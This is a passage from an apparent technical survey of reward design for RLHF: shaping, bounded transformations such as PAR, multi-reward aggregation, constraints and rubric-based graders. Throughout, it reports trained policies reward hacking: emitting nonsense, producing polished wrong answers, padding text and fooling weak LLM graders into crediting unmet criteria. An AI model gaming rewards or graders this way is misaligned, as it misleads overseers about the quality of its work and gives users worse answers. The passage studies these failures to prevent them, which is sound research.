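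A nonlinear transformation that keeps the order of the scores has no effect on best-of-n sampling. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues on these grounds that a reward model only needs to get the order right. But training with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores. Squaring rewards of 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9, so the top response's lead over the second grows from 1 to 5. With a KL coefficient β of 1, that lead multiplies the top response's odds against the second by 148 instead of 2.7.

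### Potential-based shaping

A single reward at the end of a response says little about which tokens earned it, so the designer may want to add smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based rewards, the kind that would have stopped the boat from circling, never change the best policy. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, a step from s to s′ earns

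F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so shaping adds only Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) to the total reward for a response. Subtracting Φ(prompt) doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank, but Φ(end) depends on the response, so the designer has to set it to zero.

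Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that potential-based shaping can make an agent prefer the wrong outcome if terminal states have nonzero potentials. Suppose an agent can finish in one of two states, with rewards of 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent prefers the state whose original reward is 0.

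Suppose the potential is 0.3 at the prompt and rises to 0.8 after a promising first half of the response. The policy receives the difference, 0.5, at that point. If the finished response gets a reward of 1, the last step adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, for a total of 0.7. If it gets 0, the last step adds −0.8, for a total of −0.3. Both totals equal the original reward minus 0.3, so a promising beginning doesn't increase the policy's total unless it leads to a better final response.

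When the reward arrives at the end, potential-based shaping therefore leaves every finished response's score unchanged, apart from a constant for each prompt. The ideal policy under a KL penalty also stays the same. Shaping can make learning faster, and Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for some algorithms it is equivalent to starting the learner's value estimates at the potential. But it also preserves the reward's mistakes, so if nonsense had the highest score before shaping, it still does afterwards.

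Two papers apply potential-based shaping to language models using different potentials. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) spreads the final reward over the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, and proves that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. *Length Value Model* (2026) takes its potential from a model of response length, and warns that the usual guarantee does not directly apply if that model is updated along with the policy.

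The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to miss. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trains a small network to supply an extra reward and claims that this reward can't change the best policy because it is a sum of differences in potential. But the potential isn't zero at the end. With γ = 1 the sum comes to φ(x, y) − φ(x), and φ can be any function of the finished response, so almost any extra reward would fit this form. Since Chu trains the network on preference pairs, it works much like a second reward model. The reported win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, which may well be a real improvement, but the policy could exploit this extra reward like any other.

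### Transforming a single score

Six common transformations change the final score instead of adding intermediate rewards. In the table, r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function used in the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Transformation | Formula | Fixed upper limit? |
|---|---|---|
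| Centring | r − r_ref | No |
| Standardising | (r − μ) / s | No |
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | Only if μ and s are fixed |
| Min-max scaling | (r − min) / (max − min) | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 0 |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | σ(r − r_ref) | 1 |

Centring subtracts a constant for each prompt, so it can steady training without changing its target. Standardising with one mean and standard deviation for all prompts only changes β. But if the designer keeps updating these statistics during training, β effectively drifts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that the statistics fluctuate sharply early on and destabilise training, so it calculates them once, from the fine-tuned model's responses, and freezes them.

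Clipping can also fail when its limits are based on moving statistics. In the example with good, padded and nonsensical responses, the rewards under the reference policy have a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.57. Clipping at one standard deviation above the mean lowers the scores of padding and nonsense to 1.72. If the policy starts producing nonsense 56% of the time, the mean rises to 3.9 and the standard deviation to 2.4. This raises the upper limit to 6.3, so clipping no longer reduces the 6 points that nonsense receives.

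Min-max scaling keeps rewards within a fixed range, but one extreme score squeezes all the others together. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect this is why the method gave inconsistent results in their experiments.

The log-sigmoid comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which derives it from a definition of the goal. A response is good if a rater would prefer it to the reference response. The goal is for the policy to produce what the reference policy would produce if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(good). At β = 1, the tilting formula gives the same policy if the reward is log P(good), which under Bradley-Terry is log σ(r − r_ref).

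Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With raw rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the second response's odds over the first by ten, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. With the log-sigmoid, training multiplies those odds by 1.01. Below the reference score, the log-sigmoid is almost straight, so the policy still gains a lot by improving poor responses.

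The reference score has to suit the prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used a stock refusal for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's scores for helpfulness. When they used zero for every prompt, the results were worse than with no transformation, as one would expect when the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Centring alone changed nothing. They also trained policies with a range of KL coefficients, and at every KL divergence the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one. The policies, from Google's PaLM 2 family, relied less on lists and on advice to consult a professional. (The logarithm also makes it easier to combine several rewards.)

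*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm. Its PAR reward is the reward model's predicted probability that a response beats one from the reference policy. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten reference responses, though one worked about as well.

### What a bound does to nonsense

The next table shows four of these rewards for the same three responses, with a reference score of 1. The last two columns give the share of nonsense in the ideal policy.

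| Reward | Good | Padded | Nonsense | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 2 | 6 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 7% | 99% |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.01 | 3.5% | 64% |
| PAR | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 2.5% | 42% |

Some of this improvement comes only from rescaling. Min-max scaling divides every gap by five here, which has exactly the same effect as multiplying β by five. PAR also shrinks the scale, since the sigmoid has a slope of one quarter at the reference score. PAR at β = 0.5 is therefore more fairly compared with the raw reward at β = 2. Both policies produce about 15% padding, but the raw reward leads to 10% nonsense and PAR to 2.5%. That difference comes from the shape of the sigmoid, which shrinks a large lead more than a modest one.

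Bounding the reward with PAR lowers the β at which nonsense overtakes good answers from about 1.1, with the raw reward, to about 0.11. PAR doesn't correct the error because it keeps the order of the scores, so nonsense still overtakes good answers when β is small enough.

In general, if all rewards lie between 0 and B, the ideal policy's KL divergence can't exceed B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove a bound of this order. For PAR, B is 1, so the limit is 10 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used in their main comparison, the limit is 200, which hardly restricts the policy.

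Wang, Lin and colleagues also prove that, if the original scores were exactly what the user wanted, the best bounded reward would give B to every response above a threshold that varies by prompt and 0 to every response below it. In practice they smooth the step into a sigmoid, giving a curve like PAR's with a different centre. In tests that steered two 8-billion-parameter models while they wrote, without training them, this reward produced higher average scores than raw, standardised or min-max rewards. Capping the scores erased differences between good responses and sometimes did worse than no cap. However, the theorem assumes that the original scores are right, and a threshold reward based on the scores in this example would give full marks to nonsense.

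### The PAR experiments

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They evaluated ten checkpoints over one pass through the data. The table compares the last checkpoint for each method with the fine-tuned model that PPO started from. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for length, and for MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10.

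| Method | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Standardising | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate of 0.1% means the policy has stopped answering the prompts. When asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on the raw reward began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rates for WARM and min-max scaling fell, while PAR's stayed high.

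The scores near zero seem to show mostly that the test was harsh, not that those methods are bad. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, and in a separate test Fu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw reward. They don't report benchmark scores for a baseline with its own best coefficient. The table also uses the last checkpoint, after several of the policies had collapsed, and they acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. ODIN had beaten tuned baselines in its own paper.

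The experiment is good evidence that PAR tolerates a weak penalty and overlong training, but much weaker evidence of how PAR compares with the other methods when all are tuned. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' comparison at equal KL divergence is better designed for that purpose, although it tested only the log-sigmoid.

Fu and colleagues' first design principle is that the reward should be bounded. Lowering the ceiling on the raw reward improved the win rate, but their other evidence is the effect of a larger KL coefficient, which supports limiting optimisation in general rather than bounds in particular. Their second principle is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. Centred curves, which are steepest where the policy starts, did better than uncentred ones. A sigmoid shifted to the right learned slowly and still led to reward hacking later.

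They also compared the reward model's predicted preference with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two rose together until the predicted probability of beating the reference response reached about 0.8, after which they agreed less closely. That probability corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, about two-thirds of its maximum. PAR therefore keeps rewarding the policy for moving into the range where the scores are unreliable. A designer could measure where agreement weakens for their own reward model and make the curve level off sooner.

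### The critic, and training without one

If PAR's ideal policy at β = 0.005 can still be almost pure nonsense, its success probably comes more from the course of training than from the optimum. Near the top of the curve, raising the score further barely increases the policy's reward. Fu and colleagues also point to PPO's critic, which has trouble predicting large rewards because they vary a lot. Poor predictions can lead to overly large policy updates. The critic's loss was indeed steadier with PAR.

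Their theorem adds little to this explanation, because it only limits the variance of the total discounted reward to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their γ of 0.999. The limit on a single reward supports the explanation better, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

Further runs on HH-RLHF, with GPT-5-nano as the judge, suggest that PAR addresses two separate problems. With the raw reward, Gemma2-9B's reward at first rose while its win rate fell, which is overoptimisation. After about 2,600 steps, the reward collapsed and the win rate fell to zero, which looks like an optimisation failure. Neither happened with PAR. Qwen3-4B was stable with either reward.

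PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52%, and with PAR it ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw reward, at 84% versus 81% with PAR. Fu and colleagues take this as support for the critic explanation, but GRPO also standardises the rewards in each group, which removes much of the scale that PAR would otherwise control. Vojnovic and Yun show that only the order of the rewards matters in groups of two. PAR with a single reference score would therefore have no effect in such groups. An experiment that removed the critic without standardising the rewards would separate the two explanations.

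Fu and colleagues also suggest using PAR to decide when to stop training. In their runs, the win rate was high around when the training reward levelled off, so a developer could stop there without running an external benchmark at every checkpoint. However, a sigmoid levels off whenever raw scores get high enough, whether or not the responses are good. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the average PAR reward rises from 0.53 to 0.78, at which point 42% of the responses are nonsense. A plateau is a reason to stop and read some responses, but it isn't evidence that they are good.

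## Combining several rewards

An assistant usually has to meet several requirements, such as being correct, brief and polite, so designers often score each one separately and add up the scores. A policy can exploit the total even if every score measures exactly what it should.

### How a weighted sum goes wrong

Suppose a reward for mathematics gives one point for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for staying within a length limit. A correct answer that is within the limit but in the wrong format earns two points, and so does a wrong answer that is within the limit and in the required format. The tilting formula uses only the total, so it multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor.

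A response that meets all three requirements still earns the most, so the ideal policy would favour it. The problem arises during training, because format and length are much easier to learn than mathematics. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard problem. Four are wrong but short and well formatted (2 points), two are correct but long and badly formatted (1 point), and two meet none of the requirements (0 points). The correct answers score below the average of 1.25, so training makes them less likely. As well-formatted wrong answers become more common, fewer groups contain a correct answer, and training has fewer chances to reinforce one.

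Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 mathematics problems using GRPO with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together gained about 0.70, which more than offset the 0.17 loss in accuracy. Responses became much shorter, and wrong answers that satisfied the format and length rewards soon dominated.

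The next table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. "Overall" is the plain average of the other three columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on whatever is improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

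Fixed weights get a higher overall score than the adaptive method, and the method with the highest score made the model less accurate than it was before training. The evaluation has the same flaw as the reward, because format and length can make up for wrong answers in both. Anyone who combines rewards should therefore report each one separately.

### Weights that adapt

Yuan and colleagues recalculate the weights during training from three signals for each component:

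- shortfall: softplus(5 × (average of all components − average of this one))
- volatility: 1 + standard deviation / average
- progress: softplus(−5 × recent change in the average)

Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of max(0, z). The method multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1. A component therefore gains weight when it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

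At about step 40, accuracy averages roughly 0.09, while format and length each average roughly 0.94. If these averages have not changed recently and all three rewards are treated as all-or-nothing, accuracy gets a weight of 2.87 and the other two get 0.06 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length then earns 0.13 points, while a correct answer that fails on both earns 2.87.

The volatility and shortfall signals largely overlap when the reward is 0 or 1. Volatility, the standard deviation divided by the average, is then highest when success is rare, so it mostly measures shortfall.

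The method also helped outside mathematics. When Llama 3.1-8B was trained to answer questions with citations, fixed weights raised its citation score on one dataset from 38.9 to 71.7, but its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised both scores, to 77.0 and 65.3.

The evidence that adaptive weights prevent a collapse is stronger than the evidence that they improve on the original model. Most results come from single runs, and the 60.7% is the best of 12 settings that Yuan and colleagues tried. The other 11 average 57.4%, 1.5 points above the original model. Fixed weights don't always cause a collapse. With PPO instead of GRPO, the same fixed weights left accuracy at 54.3%, and a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under GRPO with fixed weights.

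A simpler remedy would be to give accuracy a larger fixed weight. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised accuracy only to 45.9%. But a correct answer that fails on format and length then earns 1.5 points, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies both. Weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which they did not test, would put every correct answer above every wrong one.

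Adaptive weighting gives the weakest component the most weight, on the assumption that it deserves it. That was right here because accuracy was both the hardest reward and the most important. But if a component scores low because its grader is broken, the method will put more weight on the broken grader.

### Normalising each reward separately

Training may not apply the weights a designer chose. GRPO standardises the total reward within each group of rollouts, so a component that varies a lot has more influence than one that varies little. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive that, if the components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. They propose standardising each component within the group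 before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, then standardise the sum again over the whole batch. They address a different problem, which is that in a group of two rollouts, GRPO treats totals of 0 and 1 exactly like totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on two requirements instead of one. Separate normalisation gives the second pair twice the signal. *Decomposer* (2026), which turns symbolic music into programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later adopted the method.

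This repairs differences of scale, and that can matter a great deal. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, switching from GRPO to GDPO with equal weights raised accuracy from 37.5% to 52.5%. But it doesn't make a hard reward as easy to learn as an easy one. When Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens, a small model earned nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness dipped. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. (It also wrote far shorter answers, which was part of the aim.)

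Separate normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. If one rollout in 16 breaks the format, its format score is 3.9 standard deviations below the average, so the penalty is as large as the bonus for being the only correct answer among the 16. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a poor default when one objective is safety and another is style. A designer can still weight the normalised scores, and a given weight then has roughly the same effect for every component.

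### Paying for format only when the answer is right

Gating gives the easy reward only to responses that pass a threshold on the important one. For example, if a brevity reward is gated on correctness, a short correct answer gets 2 points, a long correct answer gets 1, and any wrong answer gets 0.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared gating with lowering the weight on length. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Gating raised the model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above that of the untrained model, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the number of overlong answers, as expected.

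A gate is probably the best choice when a program can check the important requirement, but it has drawbacks. If every rollout in a group is wrong, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing about format from that prompt. The gate also depends on the accuracy of the check, so a program that passes by returning memorised test outputs receives the style reward too. The gated reward should never be negative, since otherwise a correct answer can lose points for poor style when a wrong answer would not.

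### Constraints

Some requirements are limits rather than goals. Nobody wants an assistant to become ever more harmless at the expense of everything else, only harmless enough. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and then solve

maximise E[r(x, y)], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. In practice, the policy trains on r − λc. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under the limit.

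For a limit to be meaningful, the scores need a fixed zero point, which Bradley-Terry comparisons alone don't provide. Crowdworkers therefore also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. The workers also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harm separately, with 69.0% agreement on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

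Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. These results don't isolate the multiplier's contribution, because each round brought new comparisons and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harm. A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, the extreme weights sacrificed one objective for the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the constrained method.

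In theory, though, a constraint has no better optimum than a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines soft objectives that have fixed weights with hard constraints that have multipliers. Once the multipliers are fixed, the reward is a weighted sum. The advantage of a constraint is that training finds the weight and can change it along the way. A fixed weight between those that Dai and colleagues tried might have worked as well.

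The greater weakness is that the constraint limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every response, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that each one complies. Nine responses with a cost of −1 can therefore offset one with a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit, and instead requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a further successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses rare but severe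 harm more directly.

Constraints can also stop a reward from rising too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue conversations with two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. They found the "proxy point" of each reward, the value beyond which a separate evaluation score began to fall. They then trained the policy to hit both points while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

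This method scored better than a tuned weighted sum over five random seeds, and held up better when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% too high or too low did worse. Because the rewards are correlated, the best thresholds for the two together differed from the best threshold for each alone. The designer therefore has to find the thresholds jointly, which requires access to the gold reward. The experiments also used GPT-2, which was already an old model at the time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and had to change how it bounded the multipliers, because they stayed high for too long after the policy had met its target.

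### Adding log-sigmoids

The log-sigmoid transformation from the previous section also offers a way to combine rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add the transformed scores:

log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂)

Each term is the log-probability that a response beats the reference on one property, so the sum is the log-probability that it beats the reference on both, if the two judgements are independent for a given response.

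Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores both add up to 4.39. But the chance of being good on both counts is 81% for the first and 45% for the second, so the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 1.8 at β = 1 and by about 400 at β = 0.1. No improvement in harmlessness could raise the second response's log-sigmoid sum to the first's, because each term is at most zero.

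Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid sum more often beat the reference policy's typical response on both properties at once. They did so even at low KL divergence, where there is little overoptimisation, so the gain seems to come from how the scores are combined and not only from the bound on each. The judge was a larger model trained on the same comparisons, so this evaluation would not detect bias in the labels.

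The protection is weaker when a response is far below the reference on both properties, because the curve is almost straight there and a point gained on one property offsets a point lost on the other. The independence assumption can also fail. If a confident tone raises both scores, for example, the sum counts it twice.

### Four responses, four rules

In the following example, two reward models score four responses for correctness and presentation, with the reference response at zero on both. The gate counts presentation only if correctness is above zero. The constrained version maximises presentation while keeping average correctness at 1 or more. At β = 1, this gives correctness a multiplier of 1.29. The last row shows how often the ideal policy produces the polished wrong answer.

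| Response and its share in the reference policy | Correctness | Presentation | Sum | Gate | Constraint | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 20% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | −0.44 |
| Correct but untidy, 40% | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | −1.44 |
| Polished but wrong, 10% | −2 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 3.4 | −2.13 |
| Poor, 30% | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2.3 | −2.63 |
| Polished but wrong, at β = 1 | | | 51% | 0.3% | 25% | 5% |

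Summing the rewards ranks the polished wrong answer first. The constraint is met, with average correctness exactly 1, but a quarter of the answers are wrong, and that share stays near 25% however small β becomes. Raising the required average to 1.5 only halves that share. A constraint on average correctness therefore suits a designer who can tolerate some failures, as long as they stay rare on average.

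With both the gate and the log-sigmoid sum, the polished answer becomes rarer as β shrinks. The gate is stricter but requires a threshold that the designer trusts. The log-sigmoid sum requires only a sensible reference response, and it adds little reward if training discovers even more attractive layouts. Raising the presentation score from 6 to 10 would add 4 points to the plain sum but about 0.002 to the log-sigmoid sum.

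### Penalties for length, repetition and mixed languages

Designers often add a small penalty when they notice an unwanted behavior. Each new term changes the balance between the existing ones, as user ratings did in GPT-4o's reward, and gives the policy something new to exploit.

**Length.** A policy can avoid a length penalty by leaving out the reasoning, as Qwen3-4B did. An average length score can also hide growth in the longest responses. In one of Liu, Dong and colleagues' GRPO runs, the score stayed almost perfect while the longest responses in each batch grew sharply after about 400 steps. Ichihara and colleagues rewarded answers for being close in length to a reference answer, alongside a reward model that tends to favour long ones. With GRPO, the reward model's score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising the two rewards separately prevented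 this imbalance, but both scores stayed near their starting values, so training achieved very little.

**Repetition.** A typical penalty counts how many short word sequences have already occurred in the response. If it counts sequences of four words, a policy can repeat a sentence without penalty by replacing every fourth word with a new one. The count also penalises repetition that the reader needs, as in program code, legal definitions or a song's chorus. It seems wiser to penalise only extreme repetition, and only if the repetitive text was receiving a high reward, since otherwise the optimiser is probably the cause.

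**Mixed languages.** DeepSeek's language score for R1 is the share of words in the target language, which a policy could raise by adding padding. If 20 of 100 words are foreign, adding 100 words in the target language raises the share from 80% to 90%. A reward for some other quality can also push a policy out of the target language. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability measure gave good scores to text that wasn't Chinese, and under GRPO the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

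Normalising the rewards separately cut that share to 5.6%. Under ordinary GRPO, a large penalty on any output that a language detector didn't recognise as Chinese cut it to 1.2%. The penalty also raised the policy's win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 33.2% to 71.5%. Separate normalisation without the penalty reached 71.7%, and both together reached 74.0%. In this case, correcting the faulty component worked about as well as changing how the rewards were combined.

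## Writing rubrics and choosing automated graders

A rubric lists weighted criteria for judging responses to one prompt. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the sum of the weights of those criteria. A policy can therefore gain reward by fooling the grader, or by meeting every criterion of a rubric that leaves out something important.

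### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics spread because most questions in fields such as medicine have no final answer that a program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes two other advantages over a reward model's single number: people can read why a response got its score, and designers can control which qualities earn reward.

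A common formula is

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. It isn't, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. The rubric gives 4 points for advising against ibuprofen, 2 for suggesting paracetamol instead, and −4 for any dangerous claim. A response that only advises against ibuprofen scores (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8, because avoiding a dangerous claim counts as 4 points. An empty response also gets those 4 points, so it scores 0.4.

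Another common version adds the signed weights, divides by the sum of the positive ones and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The same two responses then score 0.67 and 0. Without the clipping, the two versions would have the same effect under GRPO, because for any one prompt their scores differ only by a constant offset and a scale factor. With clipping, a response that contains only a dangerous claim scores 0, the same as an empty response, so the policy can't learn that the dangerous one is worse.

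### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's progress comes from fooling the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

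Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

This is a cautious measure, because a single panel model can clear a credit by accepting it.

| Grader and field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
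| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the small policy did.

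An agreement of 83% may not be good enough for training because, like a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, it is weak evidence of how accurately the grader will score the responses that the policy later learns to write.

The 15–21% for the strong grader is harder to interpret because some of the rejected credits may be the panel's errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts on another set of responses, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's own members. They also ran each configuration only once.

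They used GPT-5.4 to describe each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and a smaller model to sort them into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented for the warfarin question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Response that the grader wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol" | Warns about bleeding but suggests nothing |
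| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Tells the user not to take ibuprofen" | Says that ibuprofen affects clotting and leaves it there |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "Says that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely with warfarin" | Says that ibuprofen can have side effects |

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both graders already had instructions to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to help. Splitting a criterion that has several parts into separate criteria seems more promising. The wording of a criterion also matters, because under the same instructions a list that follows "such as" requires only one of its items.

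### Better scores, worse answers

A strong grader doesn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

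The likely reason is that most criteria reward mentioning something. In a sample of 500 rubrics, criteria that require the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a format carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require claims to be true or something to be absent carried 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

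This evidence is correlational. The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral either, because the panel had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in another setup and traced much of it to adding up the criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each prompt's own detailed rubric. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in the text.

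| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
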